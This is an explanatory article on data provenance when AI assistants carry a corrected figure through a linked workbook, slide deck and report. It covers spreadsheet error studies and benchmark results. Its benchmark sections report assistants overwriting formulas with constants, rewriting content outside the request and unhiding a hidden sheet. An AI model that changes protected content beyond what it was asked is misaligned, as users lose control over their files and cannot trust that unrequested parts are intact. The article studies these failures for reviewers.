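# Tracing where each number came from when AI edits several linked documents

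## What it means to trace a number through a workbook, a slide deck and a report

Data provenance is the record of where a value came from and what people or programs did to it on the way. In office work, the values are mostly figures such as a sales total or a growth rate. Someone calculates them in a spreadsheet, copies some into a slide deck and quotes a few in a report. The same figure then sits in three files, and correcting it in one leaves the other two out of date. Tracing a number means working backwards from where a reader meets it to the data and calculations behind it, and forwards from a changed value to every place that depends on it.

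People have long done this by hand. An AI assistant, a program that uses a language model to carry out requests made in ordinary words, can now correct the cell, redraw the chart and rewrite the sentence with nobody watching. Whoever signs the report then has to find out whether the figures in the three finished files are right.

### One wrong cell

Suppose a company has three sales regions. Its workbook (a spreadsheet file, such as one made in Excel or Google Sheets) holds one quarter's sales in $ million and last year's figure for comparison.

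| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Region | Sales | Share |
| 2 | North | 4.20 | 42% |
| 3 | South | 3.10 | 31% |
| 4 | West | 2.70 | 27% |
| 5 | Total | 10.00 | |
| 6 | Last year | 8.00 | |
| 7 | Growth | 25% | |

A slide deck charts the three regions under the headline "up 25%". The written report includes the sentence "Sales rose 25% to $10.0 million, and North brought in 42%."

The company also keeps a sales ledger, and it treats the ledger as the source of record, the place whose value counts as correct when copies disagree. In the ledger West's sales are 2.07. Most likely somebody swapped two digits while typing. (Bookkeepers have an old check for this: swapping two digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine in its last place, and the gap here is 0.63.)

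With West at 2.07, the total is 4.20 + 3.10 + 2.07 = 9.37. Growth is 9.37 / 8.00 − 1, or 17.1%. West's share falls to 2.07 / 9.37 = 22.1%, South's rises to 33.1%, and North's rises to 4.20 / 9.37 = 44.8%.

An error in one region made the old total less than 7% too high, but correcting it cuts the growth rate by nearly a third, which makes a very good year only fairly good. Growth depends on the difference between two totals, and the whole 0.63 correction comes out of that difference, which shrinks from 2.00 to 1.37.

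The change to North is easier to miss. North's sales were 4.20 both before and after the correction, but the sentence about North's share is now wrong because the share is North's sales divided by total sales, which include West's. Someone who searches the report for "West" will find nothing to fix.

A dependent figure is any number or statement, in any file, that must change when a given value changes. The West cell has ten dependent figures. Five are in the workbook (the total, the growth rate and three shares), two are in the deck (the headline and West's bar in the chart) and three are in the report (the growth rate, the total and North's share).

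### Formulas, typed values and links

In a spreadsheet, a dependent figure updates automatically only if it is stored as a formula. A cell can contain either a typed value, which someone entered directly, or a formula, which calculates a number from other cells. The formula refers to those cells by column letter and row number. The total in B5, for example, is =SUM(B2:B4), which adds up everything from B2 to B4. Growth is =B5/B6-1, and North's share is =B2/B5. If someone enters 2.07 in B4, the spreadsheet program automatically recalculates B5, then the growth rate and the shares that use B5.

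The regional figures and last year's 8.00 are typed values, which is fine because they are input data. Typing a number is a problem when the number should be calculated. A typed 10.00 and a calculated 10.00 look the same on the screen, and you can tell them apart only by selecting the cell and looking at its contents, or by turning on the display of formulas.

A live link is a formula or connection that refreshes a value from its source. Every formula inside the workbook is a live link, but someone has to set up the links between files. A workbook can refer to cells in another workbook, and Word and PowerPoint can hold a table or chart connected to Excel. Many of these links refresh only when a person opens the file or asks for an update, and they can break when someone moves or renames the source. People nearly always type the numbers in headlines and sentences rather than linking them.

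Charts can look linked to a workbook when they aren't. When someone inserts a chart from PowerPoint's own menu, PowerPoint stores a separate copy of the data in a small workbook inside the slide file and draws the chart from that. Correcting the original workbook doesn't change this copy, so the slide still shows West at 2.70, with no error message. A chart pasted as a picture is even harder to fix because it contains no data to correct. In the example, the deck's chart has its own copy of the data, and the headline and the report sentence are plain text. The five dependent figures in the workbook therefore update automatically, but someone has to find and change the other five.

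### What provenance and lineage cover

Suppose a reviewer asks where the "42%" in the report came from. The full answer, which is the figure's provenance, might be that an analyst copied it from cell C2 on a certain afternoon, that C2 divides North's sales (B2) by the total for three regions (B5), and that another analyst had entered the West figure incorrectly from the ledger the week before. Lineage is the part of provenance that links the value to the data and calculations behind it. Here it runs from the sentence to C2, from C2 to B2 and B5, from B5 to the three regional cells, and from those to the ledger. Lineage leaves out the names and dates. Database researchers have defined several formal kinds of provenance, but the plain sense is enough for this case. Because the West figure is in the lineage of North's share, correcting it also affects the sentence about North.

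A workbook with its formulas intact already records most of where its numbers came from. Sumit Chauhan, who runs the Office product group at Microsoft, argues from this in *Excel as a Literate Computation Surface for AI* (2026) that an AI's analysis is easier to check when it is written as cells and formulas than when it comes as a finished answer, because a reviewer can dispute one cell and follow the references from there. That seems right for a single workbook, but the references stop at the edge of the file. The only link between C2 and the report was a copy and paste, which left no reference to follow. Of the ten figures that depend on West, the five outside the workbook therefore need the most help.

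### How an assistant edits a file

The assistant handles a file differently from a colleague who has it open, and that difference explains a good deal about its mistakes.

1. Software around the language model reads the file and passes its contents to the model, usually as text: cell addresses with their values (and perhaps their formulas), the words on a slide, the paragraphs of a report.
2. The model generates text or code in reply. This may be a replacement sentence, a command that sets B4 to 2.07, or a short program.
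3. The software carries out the command or runs the program, and writes the result back into the file.

On a longer job the assistant goes round this loop many times, often reading the file again to check the last change.

According to Anthropic's *Claude now works with Google Docs, Sheets, and Slides* (2026), the Claude assistant opens in a sidebar, reads the open file, detects which cells or text the user has selected, and makes changes directly. In a spreadsheet, it can write formulas. For heavier work, such as cleaning data, it can load a range of cells into the programming language Python and write the results back.

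A formula can be lost on that last route. An Excel file stores both a cell's formula and its most recent result, and a program can read either. If it reads only results, the model receives 10.00 for cell B5 and no sign that the number is a sum. The formula can also be lost when a program writes to the file. If the program adds three numbers in Python and writes the answer into B5 instead of writing =SUM(B2:B4), the cell holds a typed value, although the sheet displays the same number.

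A setting controls how much of this a person sees. By default, Claude shows each change on a card and waits for approval. In "Accept all edits" mode, Claude works through the task without stopping. Approving dozens of cards is tedious, so people will probably choose the second mode for long jobs with many files, where a mistake is hardest to find afterwards.

### The assistants on offer at the end of 2026

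All four large American AI companies now sell or are testing tools that can work on spreadsheets, slides and documents, though the tools differ in how far a single request can extend across files.

Microsoft has gone furthest in combining the three. Spataro (2026), in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, announced on November 17 that Office in Copilot was generally available, and Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint*, reported the launch from the event. A part of Copilot called Cowork handles jobs with many steps. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) describes a use much like the sales example, in which finance teams pull forecasts from several workbooks into a memo for the board. Microsoft says nearly 80% of the Fortune 500 use Cowork, but this is the seller's own figure and doesn't show how many people in each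 firm use it or for what. Another agent, Autopilot, works in the background and can run even when the user's computer is off, according to an AFP report in New Vision, *Microsoft integrates Word, Excel deeper into Copilot* (2026). In November it was only beginning to reach customers in Microsoft's early-access programme.

Anthropic offers the Google sidebar as a public beta on all paid plans. It also offers connectors that let Claude create and edit Google files from a chat, and recommends them when the work spans several files. Anthropic's fault notice *Claude for Microsoft 365 add-in missing for some users* (2026) indicates that Claude also runs inside Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Simons (2026) reported in *Claude now has its own workplace tools* that the company added its own spreadsheet tool, Claude Sheets, in November.

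Google's assistant, Gemini, has side panels in Docs, Sheets and the other Workspace programs. Since September, these have handled tasks that span more than one program, according to Li (2026), in *Google upgrades all Gemini side panels in Workspace*. Gemini's chat window gained a file editor too, but Rijo (2026), in *Gemini gains an in-chat editor for PDFs, Docs and Sheets*, found that slide decks were editable only on the web. A more ambitious Gemini agent works across Google's and Microsoft's office programs and can also write and run code, according to CBS News' *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent*. Sood (2026) noted in *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work* that the agent was still in private preview for enterprise customers in October.

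In September, OpenAI announced document, slide and spreadsheet apps inside ChatGPT (Shipper, 2026, *Vibe Check*). Its add-in for Word is more limited. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Word*, the add-in works with the open document and cannot refer to other files on the computer, so the user has to paste in anything else it needs. If the user asks it to update the sales report after the ledger correction but doesn't paste in the new shares, it cannot get them from the workbook.

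### The faulty edit

A user now asks an assistant with access to all three files to correct West to 2.07, the figure in the ledger, everywhere. The assistant works without stopping for approval. It enters 2.07 in the West cell, then calculates the new total and types 9.37 into B5, overwriting the SUM formula. It corrects the chart's copy of the data and rewrites the headline. In the report, it changes the growth rate and the total but leaves "42%" as it was.

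| Dependent figure | Before | Correct | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workbook, total | 10.00 | 9.37 | 9.37, typed |
| Workbook, growth | 25% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| Workbook, North's share | 42% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| Workbook, South's share | 31% | 33.1% | 33.1% |
| Workbook, West's share | 27% | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| Deck, West's bar | 2.70 | 2.07 | 2.07 |
| Deck, headline | up 25% | up 17.1% | up 17.1% |
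| Report, growth | 25% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| Report, total | $10.0 million | $9.37 million | $9.37 million |
| Report, North's share | 42% | 44.8% | 42% |

Nine of the ten figures are right, but the edit has two faults. Leaving "42%" in place is under-editing, because the figure depends on a source that had changed. The edit also typed over the SUM formula, which the request did not authorise, and this is over-editing. The formula was protected content, which means anything in the files that an edit must leave as it was.

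Both faults are plausible. In an internal Microsoft test that Chauhan describes, a chat-based model updating a company's financial workbook overwrote calculated fields with values it had inferred, while Microsoft's Excel Agent changed only the inputs and let the formulas recalculate. The test is evidence that the mistake happens, but hardly any evidence about which product makes it more often, because Microsoft was comparing its own product with an unnamed rival on one workbook and gave no counts. OpenAI also warns users that ChatGPT can change content they meant to keep.

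The typed total causes no error until a regional figure changes. Suppose South's sales are later corrected from 3.10 to 3.30. The total should become 9.57 and growth 19.6%, but B5 stays at 9.37 and growth at 17.1%. South's share rises from 33.1% to 35.2% because its formula divides the new 3.30 by the old total. North's and West's shares don't change, so the three shares now add up to 102.1%. Anyone who notices will probably suspect the South figure, because it was changed last, rather than an edit made weeks earlier.

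"42%" immediately becomes wrong, but nothing else in the report contradicts it, because the report never gives North's sales in dollars. A list of the assistant's changes wouldn't help much either. Since early November, according to Microsoft's release notes for Copilot, the assistant's replies in Excel have included links to the places it changed. A reviewer who follows such a link to B5 sees the correct number, 9.37, and has to look at the cell's contents to find that the formula is gone. A list of changes can't lead the reviewer to "42%", because the assistant never changed it.

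## How often spreadsheets contain errors and how one wrong cell spreads

People typed numbers over formulas, a practice called hardwiring, long before AI assistants did. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) cites a survey that found hardwiring in about 30% of an Australian mining company's spreadsheets. A workbook can therefore be wrong before an assistant opens it, so a reviewer who later finds a bad figure can't assume the assistant caused it. The chance of an older error depends on how often people get a cell wrong and how many cells feed into the figure.

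### Error rates in the laboratory

The most controlled evidence comes from laboratory studies. A researcher describes a problem in words, each participant builds a spreadsheet to solve it, and the researcher compares the result with a known solution, so the count of errors should be nearly complete. Raymond Panko, of the University of Hawaii, has collected these studies for decades. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) brings together 14 of them, in which 967 people worked alone on various tasks. On average, 3.9% of cells were wrong.

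This share is the cell error rate, and it normally counts only the cells where an error starts. In the sales example, the error in West counts once, although it also makes the total, the growth rate and the shares wrong. Programmers make errors about as often. In four large collections of software inspections, the average share of lines with errors ranged from 1.9% to 3.7%.

*Hitting the Wall* (Panko, 1996) describes an experiment in which 72 business students worked out a bid for building a wall. The task was fairly easy and required no special knowledge, but 38% of their spreadsheets contained an error. Experience may help a little. In later experiments with the same task, 24% of MBA students with considerable spreadsheet experience made an error, compared with 35% of those with little or none. Panko reports no significant difference in error rates, but the experienced group had only 17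 people, too few to rule out a real difference.

People are also poor judges of their own spreadsheets. In another experiment that Panko describes, the median participant estimated a 10% chance of having made an error, but 86% of participants had made one. So an analyst's assurance that the workbook was correct before the assistant edited it is weak evidence.

### Logic, mechanical and omission errors

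A mechanical error is a slip, such as mistyping West's 2.07 as 2.70 or pointing a formula at the wrong cell. A logic error is a wrong formula. If an analyst divided the increase in sales by this year's 10.00 instead of last year's 8.00, the workbook would show growth of 20% rather than 25%. An omission error leaves out something that belongs in the calculation, such as a fourth region that opened during the quarter.

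In one experiment, Panko and a colleague found that 45% of errors were logic errors, 23% were mechanical errors and 31% were omissions. On a different task the shares were 44%, 3% and 53%. Panko blames the higher share of omissions on the wording of the second task, which packed crew sizes, days and hours into two short sentences, making it easy to forget one of them. The mix evidently depends a good deal on the task, and you can't predict the mix in a company's accounts from either set of shares.

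Comparing cells with their sources will catch a mistyped input but not a logic error, since every input can match the ledger while the formula combines them wrongly. It will also miss an omission, because there is no cell to check. Someone who traces the total back to its parts will find only the regions already in the workbook.

### From one wrong cell to a wrong final figure

A cell error rate of 3.9% sounds tolerable until one asks about the last figure in a long calculation. Call the chance that any one cell is wrong *p*, and let *n* be the number of cells that the final figure depends on, including its own. Each cell is right with probability 1 − *p*. If errors occur independently, all *n* cells are right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one of them is wrong is

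1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

In the sales workbook, growth depends on six cells: three regional cells, the total, last year's figure and the growth formula itself. With *p* at 3.9%, the chance that at least one of them contains an error is 21%. That chance passes 50% at 18 cells and reaches 63% (1 − 0.961^25) at 25.

| Cells behind the figure | 0.4% of cells wrong | 1% wrong | 3.9% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
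| 10 | 4% | 10% | 33% |
| 25 | 10% | 22% | 63% |
| 100 | 33% | 63% | 98% |
| 500 | 87% | 99% | almost 100% |

The 0.4% column uses the lowest rate in Panko's list of field audits, which came from an audit of seven British tax spreadsheets. Even at that rate, a figure that depends on 500 cells probably has an error in at least one of them. Many workbooks are far larger. A collection of 9,120 spreadsheets from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, held over 20 million formula cells, an average of more than 2,200 per spreadsheet.

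Most of those cells are copies, though, which is the first problem with assuming independence, meaning that a mistake in one cell makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. If someone writes a formula once and copies it down 50 rows, the 50 cells will usually be right together or wrong together. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) therefore uses *n* for the number of root formulas, the ones a person wrote. If a hundred cells come from ten root formulas, *n* is 10, and at an error rate of 3.9% the chance of at least one error is 33%, rather than 98%.

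Copying can create errors too. North's share is =B2/B5. When someone copies that formula one row down, the spreadsheet program shifts both references, so South's share becomes =B3/B6. This divides South's sales by last year's total and gives 39% instead of 31%. One row further down, West's share becomes 1,080%. Anyone would notice 1,080%, but 39% could easily end up on a slide. Writing B5 as B$5 in the original formula keeps the row fixed when the formula is copied.

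Errors also cluster in particular workbooks, because some people are more careful than others and someone who misunderstands a rule will misapply it repeatedly. Suppose half of all workbooks had no errors and the other half had a rate of 7.8%. The average would still be 3.9%, but the chance that a 25-cell calculation contained an error would fall from 63% to 43%. Panko's older collection of laboratory results fits this pattern. In that collection, 51% of the spreadsheets contained an error. Most had 25 to 50 cells, for which the formula gives 63% to 86% at the 3.9% rate. The comparison is rough because the two collections cover somewhat different studies.

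### Errors in working spreadsheets

A spreadsheet from a real office has no known correct version to compare it with, so the number of errors found depends on who looks, how long they spend and what they count as an error.

Auditors found errors in 94% of the 85 working spreadsheets behind Panko's best-known field figure. They inspected each one intensively, usually over several days. Commercial firms did most of this work. Coopers & Lybrand inspected 23 spreadsheets, KPMG inspected 22, and Lawrence and Lee inspected 30 models for financing large projects.

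The auditors used different definitions of an error. According to Panko's earlier notes, Coopers & Lybrand counted spreadsheets that were off by at least 5%, and KPMG counted "major errors". Lawrence and Lee's 30 models are the weakest part of the evidence. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, point out that Lawrence and Lee reported issues they had raised about first versions, which the developers then revised six times on average. Without those 30, about 91% of the other 55 spreadsheets still had errors. The choice of spreadsheets to audit is a bigger concern, because companies presumably pay for days of inspection when a model is large or a lot of money depends on it, and large models have more places to go wrong. By contrast, a British tax inspector's check of 273 small-business returns found errors in only 11%, counting just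 those that meant more tax to pay.

Stephen Powell, Kenneth Baker and Barry Lawson, of Dartmouth College, ran two audits. *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (2008) describes their method, in which students and recent graduates with about ten hours' training ran two checking programs and then read through the formulas. In 50 working spreadsheets, the team found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells, depending on the definition of an error. The true rate is probably higher. The auditors couldn't question the people who had built the spreadsheets, and they sometimes accepted a suspicious formula because they weren't sure it was wrong. They also spent an average of only 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet, according to *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010).

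*Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2007) reports the second audit, in which the team consulted the spreadsheets' developers. Five volunteers at each of five organisations supplied a spreadsheet. Two researchers examined each spreadsheet independently, combined their findings and discussed every suspected error with its developer. When the researchers and the developer agreed that something was an error, the team corrected it and recorded how much the most important dependent cell changed.

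The researchers raised 381 issues, of which only 117 turned out to be errors. The rest were poor practice or nothing wrong. An outside auditor who counted every issue as an error would have overstated the number of errors more than threefold. The errors were also strongly clustered. Nine of the 25 spreadsheets had none, and two from the same organisation had 22 and 44, together more than half the total. This clustering is a good reason to read the formula's percentages as upper estimates when *p* is an average over many workbooks.

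Of the 117 errors, 47 didn't change any result, often because a formula pointed to the wrong cell but that cell held the same value as the right one. Among the 66 errors for which the team could calculate a percentage change, 47 moved the result by less than 10% and four moved it by more than 100%. The largest error was worth over $100 million. Powell and colleagues conclude that many errors are harmless. That is fair for the day of the audit, but a formula that points to the wrong cell stays harmless only while the two values agree. The typed total in the sales example was also harmless until South's figure changed.

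The researchers saw no sign that people took more care when more was at stake. One of the best spreadsheets assigned nurses and doctors to shifts, where a mistake would have done little harm. Some of the most error-prone spreadsheets calculated a financial firm's tax liabilities, which ran into billions. The sample was small. Volunteers also chose what to submit after being asked for spreadsheets they understood well, so errors may be more common in spreadsheets generally.

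The studies are also hard to compare because they calculate error rates differently. Suppose a workbook has 1,000 formula cells and 100 distinct formulas, and someone gets one formula wrong and copies it into 50 cells. The error rate is 5% if you count every wrong cell, 1% if you count distinct formulas, and 0.1% if you divide the one original mistake by all the formula cells. In their review, Powell and colleagues decline to give a general rate for these reasons, though they note that no study of actual spreadsheets has shown errors to be rare. When nobody has checked the work, an error rate of 1% to 4% of distinct formulas seems a reasonable guess for planning a review. At that rate, the chance of at least one error in the 100 distinct formulas behind a figure is between 63% and 98%, or somewhat lower after allowing for clustering.

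### Failures that reached the press

Most of these errors never become public. For *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making*, Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann interviewed 45 executives, senior managers and analysts. Most could name a case in which a spreadsheet error had led directly to a loss or a bad decision, but they disagreed about how serious the problem was.

The European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group has the largest collection of publicly known spreadsheet failures, a list of "horror stories" it has kept for two decades. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) combines 101 cases from that list with 28 that came to light between mid-2024 and 2026. Thorne and Collins report 121 cases after removing duplicates, unconfirmed cases and a Babylonian clay tablet, but they also say they removed ten, which would leave 119. They used ChatGPT for a first grouping, then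 reviewed the cases by hand, moved the misplaced ones and settled on twelve categories, with one category per case.

Ordinary mistakes account for 71 of the 121. Thorne and Collins attribute 35 to formulas and logic, 19 to data entry and 17 to data handling, which covers copying, sorting and moving data between systems. In one data-entry error in 1995, an accountant for Fidelity's Magellan fund left the minus sign off a $1.3 billion loss. The spreadsheet then showed a gain, which changed the estimated payout to shareholders by about $2.6 billion, and the fund had to take back a dividend it had promised.

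Only two cases in the corpus involved broken links between sheets or files, but that doesn't show that links are safe. The corpus includes a case only if somebody traced the harm to a spreadsheet and a reporter heard about it, so it omits errors that someone caught in time and most small ones. It can show how known failures happened, but nobody knows how many spreadsheets were in use over the same years, so it doesn't provide a failure rate.

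Hidden or embedded data shows the clearest rise of any category. In these cases, a file contains information that its sender couldn't see, such as hidden rows or the stored data behind a summary table. Thorne and Collins count one case in 1995–2009, one in 2010–14, two in 2015–19 and eight in 2020–26. The worst was a British Ministry of Defence spreadsheet that exposed the details of about 18,700 Afghan applicants in 2022. The total number of cases rose too, but hidden data's share of them still grew from 3% in 2010–14 to 19% in 2020–26. I would not put much weight on the size of the rise, since Thorne and Collins added four of the eight recent cases themselves, and an embarrassing leak of personal data is easier to turn into a news story than a wrong formula. Hidden data still matters for tracing, because a hidden sheet can hold a figure's source or an out-of-date copy of it.

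### Three errors traced to their consequences

Thorne and Collins summarise three of the best-known cases. Two began with a formula error and the third with a pasting error, and each needed a different check.

Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, two economists at Harvard, reported in 2010 that countries grow much more slowly when their public debt is above 90% of yearly output. Other researchers later obtained the spreadsheet and found an averaging formula whose range stopped before the end of the data, leaving out five countries. The wrong average went into the published result, which governments cited to justify spending cuts. The critics also disputed other choices in the method, so the formula error accounts for only part of the disagreement.

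This kind of mistake is hard to see in an average, because an average of most of the countries looks like an average of all of them. It would be easier to spot in the sales workbook, where leaving West out of the total would lower it to 7.30 and make the three shares add up to 137%. Counting the countries would have exposed the error, because the number in the formula's range should equal the number in the table. A second formula beside the average can compare the two counts every time the sheet recalculates.

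In 2012, JPMorgan was using a spreadsheet-based model to measure the risk of the trades that became known as the "London Whale" affair. One formula divided by the sum of some numbers instead of their average. With two numbers, this halves the result. For example, a rise from 4 to 6 is 40% of their average (2 / 5) but only 20% of their sum (2 / 10). The error made the measured risk too low, and the bank was relying on that measure while it held the positions behind its 2012 losses. This does not establish how much of the loss the formula caused. The bank's own inquiry also found that it had approved the model under pressure, given it too few resources and relied on manual copying and pasting to run it.

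To catch this error, someone needed to test the formula on a few simple numbers, like the 4 and 6 above, and compare the result with a hand calculation. Counting rows wouldn't have helped, because all the data was present. Glancing at the result wouldn't have helped either, because a low risk figure is normal on a quiet day.

TransAlta, a Canadian power company, lost $24 million in 2003 because a trader made a cut-and-paste mistake in a spreadsheet of bids for power contracts. The mistake put prices beside the wrong contracts, though no formula was wrong. The company discovered the mistake after submitting the bids and couldn't withdraw them because they were binding.

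A check on the total can easily miss this error, because moving prices between rows doesn't change their sum. Counting the bids may not reveal it either. A tie-out, which means matching each figure in the finished document to its source, catches it. In this case, someone would have had to look up each contract in the original list by name or number and compare its intended price with the one on the bid sheet before the company sent anything.

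## What AI assistants get wrong when one change must reach several files

OfficeEditBench has 170 editing tasks for spreadsheets, slide decks and Word documents. Each task lists what the assistant must change and what it must leave alone, so a program can check the same files for both under-editing and over-editing. In *The Last Mile Is the File*, Wu and Wu (2026) used it to test WorkBuddy, Doubao and Codex (OpenAI's agent for writing code and editing files). Every OfficeEditBench score below comes from the results they froze on September 26, 2026.

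### A wrong total in a workbook and a slide deck

One task closely resembles the sales example. A workbook gives California's electricity total for January 2024 as 20,705,477 megawatt-hours, but the approved figure is 20,075,477. The 7 and the 0 are swapped, as in West's 2.70. The assistant has to correct the workbook, the chart in the slide deck and the conclusions that depend on the total. It must keep the chart editable and leave the raw records, the other states and the other months unchanged.

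An assistant that corrected only the workbook would be under-editing. If it made every correction but also rewrote the raw records, it would be over-editing, which is arguably worse because a reviewer would want to check the new total against those records.

All three products passed this task. WorkBuddy put the new total in the workbook, the conclusions, the chart and the copy of the data stored inside the chart. So these assistants can carry a number from a workbook into slides, at least when the user says which number is wrong. They did worse as the tasks became more demanding.

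| Tasks that met every requirement | WorkBuddy | Doubao | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: one file (50 tasks) | 43 | 29 | 42 |
| Medium: business edits, some across linked files (70 tasks) | 37 | 35 | 44 |
| Hard: a workbook, a deck and a document (50 tasks) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doubao's low score on the easy tasks comes almost entirely from slides, where it passed one task in 20. When a slide file doesn't have the expected structure, the checking program can't identify the objects in it and marks all the remaining checks as failed. It is therefore unknown whether Doubao's wording on those slides was right.

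### Fifty hard tasks and no complete success

In a hard task, the workbooks have 160,000 to 220,000 rows, the decks have 112 to 142 slides and the Word documents have 86 to 104 pages. Two or three further files hold the evidence for the change. In some tasks a manager has approved only part of a change, or an amendment arrives late, and in eight of them the assistant has to ask a question before it starts.

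WorkBuddy returned a complete set of files in 46 of the 50 tasks, Doubao in all 50 and Codex in 49. A set counted as complete if the checking program could read all three files, but the files might still not open properly in Excel, PowerPoint or Word. None of the 145 sets met every requirement.

A single failed check fails the whole task, so decent work can score very low. A hard task usually involves between 34 and 63 separate checks. If a product passed each of 50 checks 95% of the time, independently, it would pass the whole task only 8% of the time.

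The partial scores show that strict scoring isn't the main reason for the zeros. When the checks on required changes are weighted by importance, Codex passed 44%, Doubao 35%, and WorkBuddy 41% in the sets it delivered. No product passed all of those checks in any hard task, even before counting damage elsewhere in the files. The overall partial scores, which average 44 to 51 out of 100, slightly overstate how well the assistants did because preserving the original content earns 20 points. On most tasks, an assistant could return the files untouched and score 20.

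The assistants also often changed content they weren't asked to change. The check on document text outside the requested change failed in all 49 of Codex's sets, 45 of Doubao's 50 and 34 of WorkBuddy's 46. The equivalent check on spreadsheet cells failed in 35, 44 and 33 sets, respectively. A task counts as a failure if it has at least one mismatch, so one altered sentence counts as much as a rewritten chapter. In WorkBuddy's best-documented near miss, which scored 90, the approved figure of 43,600 for France reached both the workbook and the chart, but the review note and some content outside the request failed their checks.

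### Four edits that looked finished

The individual cases are the most useful evidence for a reviewer, because someone who only glanced at the changed figure would miss most of these errors.

In one medium task, WorkBuddy's workbook showed the correct values and its chart had the correct data. But when the checking program changed a source number, the result that depended on it didn't change. According to the person who ran the test, WorkBuddy had replaced an AVERAGE formula with a constant, the same fault as the typed 9.37 in the sales workbook. Codex passed this task, so the mistake is avoidable.

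Another task changed the definition of a late flight to one delayed by 15 minutes or more. WorkBuddy updated the rule but left a flight that was exactly 15 minutes late labeled "on time" in a summary paragraph and a table. Searching for old numbers would never find this kind of under-editing, because the number 15 was still correct and only the label had become wrong. Someone has to apply the new rule to each case again.

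A third request set a new payment deadline of 30 days after acceptance. WorkBuddy added the deadline but left out the existing condition that the supplier must provide a compliant invoice. A reviewer who checked only the new number would approve the sentence, although it now describes a different agreement.

The last case comes from the 50 easy tasks. Codex made the requested change correctly in all of them, but in eight workbooks it also made a hidden sheet called "Lists" visible. Wu and Wu don't treat this as proof that the workbooks were unusable, and a visible list of options may bother nobody. But people sometimes hide a sheet because readers aren't supposed to see it, and an assistant that unhides sheets by accident won't distinguish those from harmless lists.

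Of WorkBuddy's 33 failures on the medium tasks, 11 fell short only on the required changes, eight only on preserving the rest, and 14 on both. These are rough counts of under-editing and over-editing, because some of the checks concern file structure rather than business content. Still, they show that checking only the requested changes would miss some failures. WorkBuddy made every required change in 45 medium tasks, but eight of those failed because something else had changed. For Codex, it was five out of 49.

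Much smaller edits can also have side effects. *WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, November 2026) tested agents on correcting the formatting of a single object in a Word document. When the right formatting had to be inferred from the rest of the document, Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, left everything else intact in 89.6% of runs. About one edit in ten therefore changed something it shouldn't have, which is a high rate when one correction has ten dependent figures. Typical side effects across the agents included reworded text and formatting that spread to unrelated objects.

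Some of this damage comes from how agents open the file. A Word document is a compressed folder of text files in a format called XML. Ding and colleagues found that some agents unpacked the folder, edited the XML and packed it up again. This can break references between the document's parts. Word may then fail to open the document, or open it but discard the change without warning.

People also miss necessary changes. Nine people did the same formatting tasks by hand and got everything right in 42.5% of cases, compared with 60.2% for the best agent. The changes they did make were usually correct. The test covers only formatting, in one file at a time, so it can't show whether people would do better at carrying a sales figure through three files.

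### How far to trust OfficeEditBench

Some of the failures in OfficeEditBench are mistakes by the checking program. In another task with the California figure, Codex put exactly 20.075477 million megawatt-hours into the chart. The program rejected this value because the reference answer had been rounded to 20.0755 million, which is 23 megawatt-hours higher. In a flight task, Codex noted that the calculation left out four cancelled flights, but its notes didn't contain the Chinese phrase that the program searched for. Five of WorkBuddy's failures on easy Word tasks may come from renumbered style identifiers inside the file, which a reader would never see.

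It's hard to know how many other failures are of this kind. Wu and Wu propose that independent reviewers inspect 72 of the results without knowing which product made them, but nobody has done this yet. Such a review could also lower the scores, because a program that checks a fixed list of requirements will miss any damage that isn't on the list. Only inspecting the passes as well as the failures would reveal that damage.

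Before the tests, Wu and Wu tried the checker on files they had prepared themselves. For the hard tasks, it accepted all 50 reference answers and rejected all 50 sets of untouched files, as well as 12 deliberately faulty versions. These results make gross errors in the checker unlikely. They are weaker evidence that it handles unusual but legitimate edits correctly, since the reference answers and the checks may share assumptions.

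The ranking of the products deserves even less weight than the pass rates. The results describe whole products at one point in time and don't compare models under equal conditions. Some of WorkBuddy's results came from a second or third attempt, and Doubao's hard results include corrections and reruns. The 50 hard tasks share only four sets of source material, so a product that misreads one set can fail a dozen tasks for related reasons. I would use OfficeEditBench as a catalogue of what can go wrong and its pass rates as a rough guide to how often.

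### From one edit to several documents

If the trouble comes from keeping several things consistent, the same model should do much better on a single edit than on a job that spans documents. Jiang, Cao and colleagues tested this in *DocOps* (July 2026) with 210 tasks in Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files. Fifty tasks need a single edit, 40 combine a few edits in one file, 60 are longer jobs on one complex document, and 60 draw on several documents.

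The best combination, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in Codex with written instructions for handling each file type, passed 141 of the 210 tasks (67.1%). Averaged over all the settings in which Jiang and colleagues ran it, GPT-5.5 passed 72.5% of the single edits but only 23.7% of the tasks that involved several documents.

That average includes DocTools, a setting that gave the model a fixed set of document commands and no way to run its own code. GPT-5.5 passed only 29 tasks (13.8%) with DocTools. This weak result doesn't explain the drop from single edits to cross-document tasks. Even if GPT-5.5 failed every cross-document task with DocTools, its average on those tasks in the other three settings would be only about 32%. Its single-edit average in those three must be at least 77%, because at most 29 of its single-edit passes came from DocTools. Without DocTools, the pass rate is therefore still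 at least 45 percentage points lower on cross-document tasks than on single edits.

In DocTools, the same model passed anywhere from 13.8% to 67.1% of the tasks, depending on the software around it. How an assistant reads and writes files makes a large difference, so a company can't rely on a score for the underlying model to tell how reliable its assistant is.

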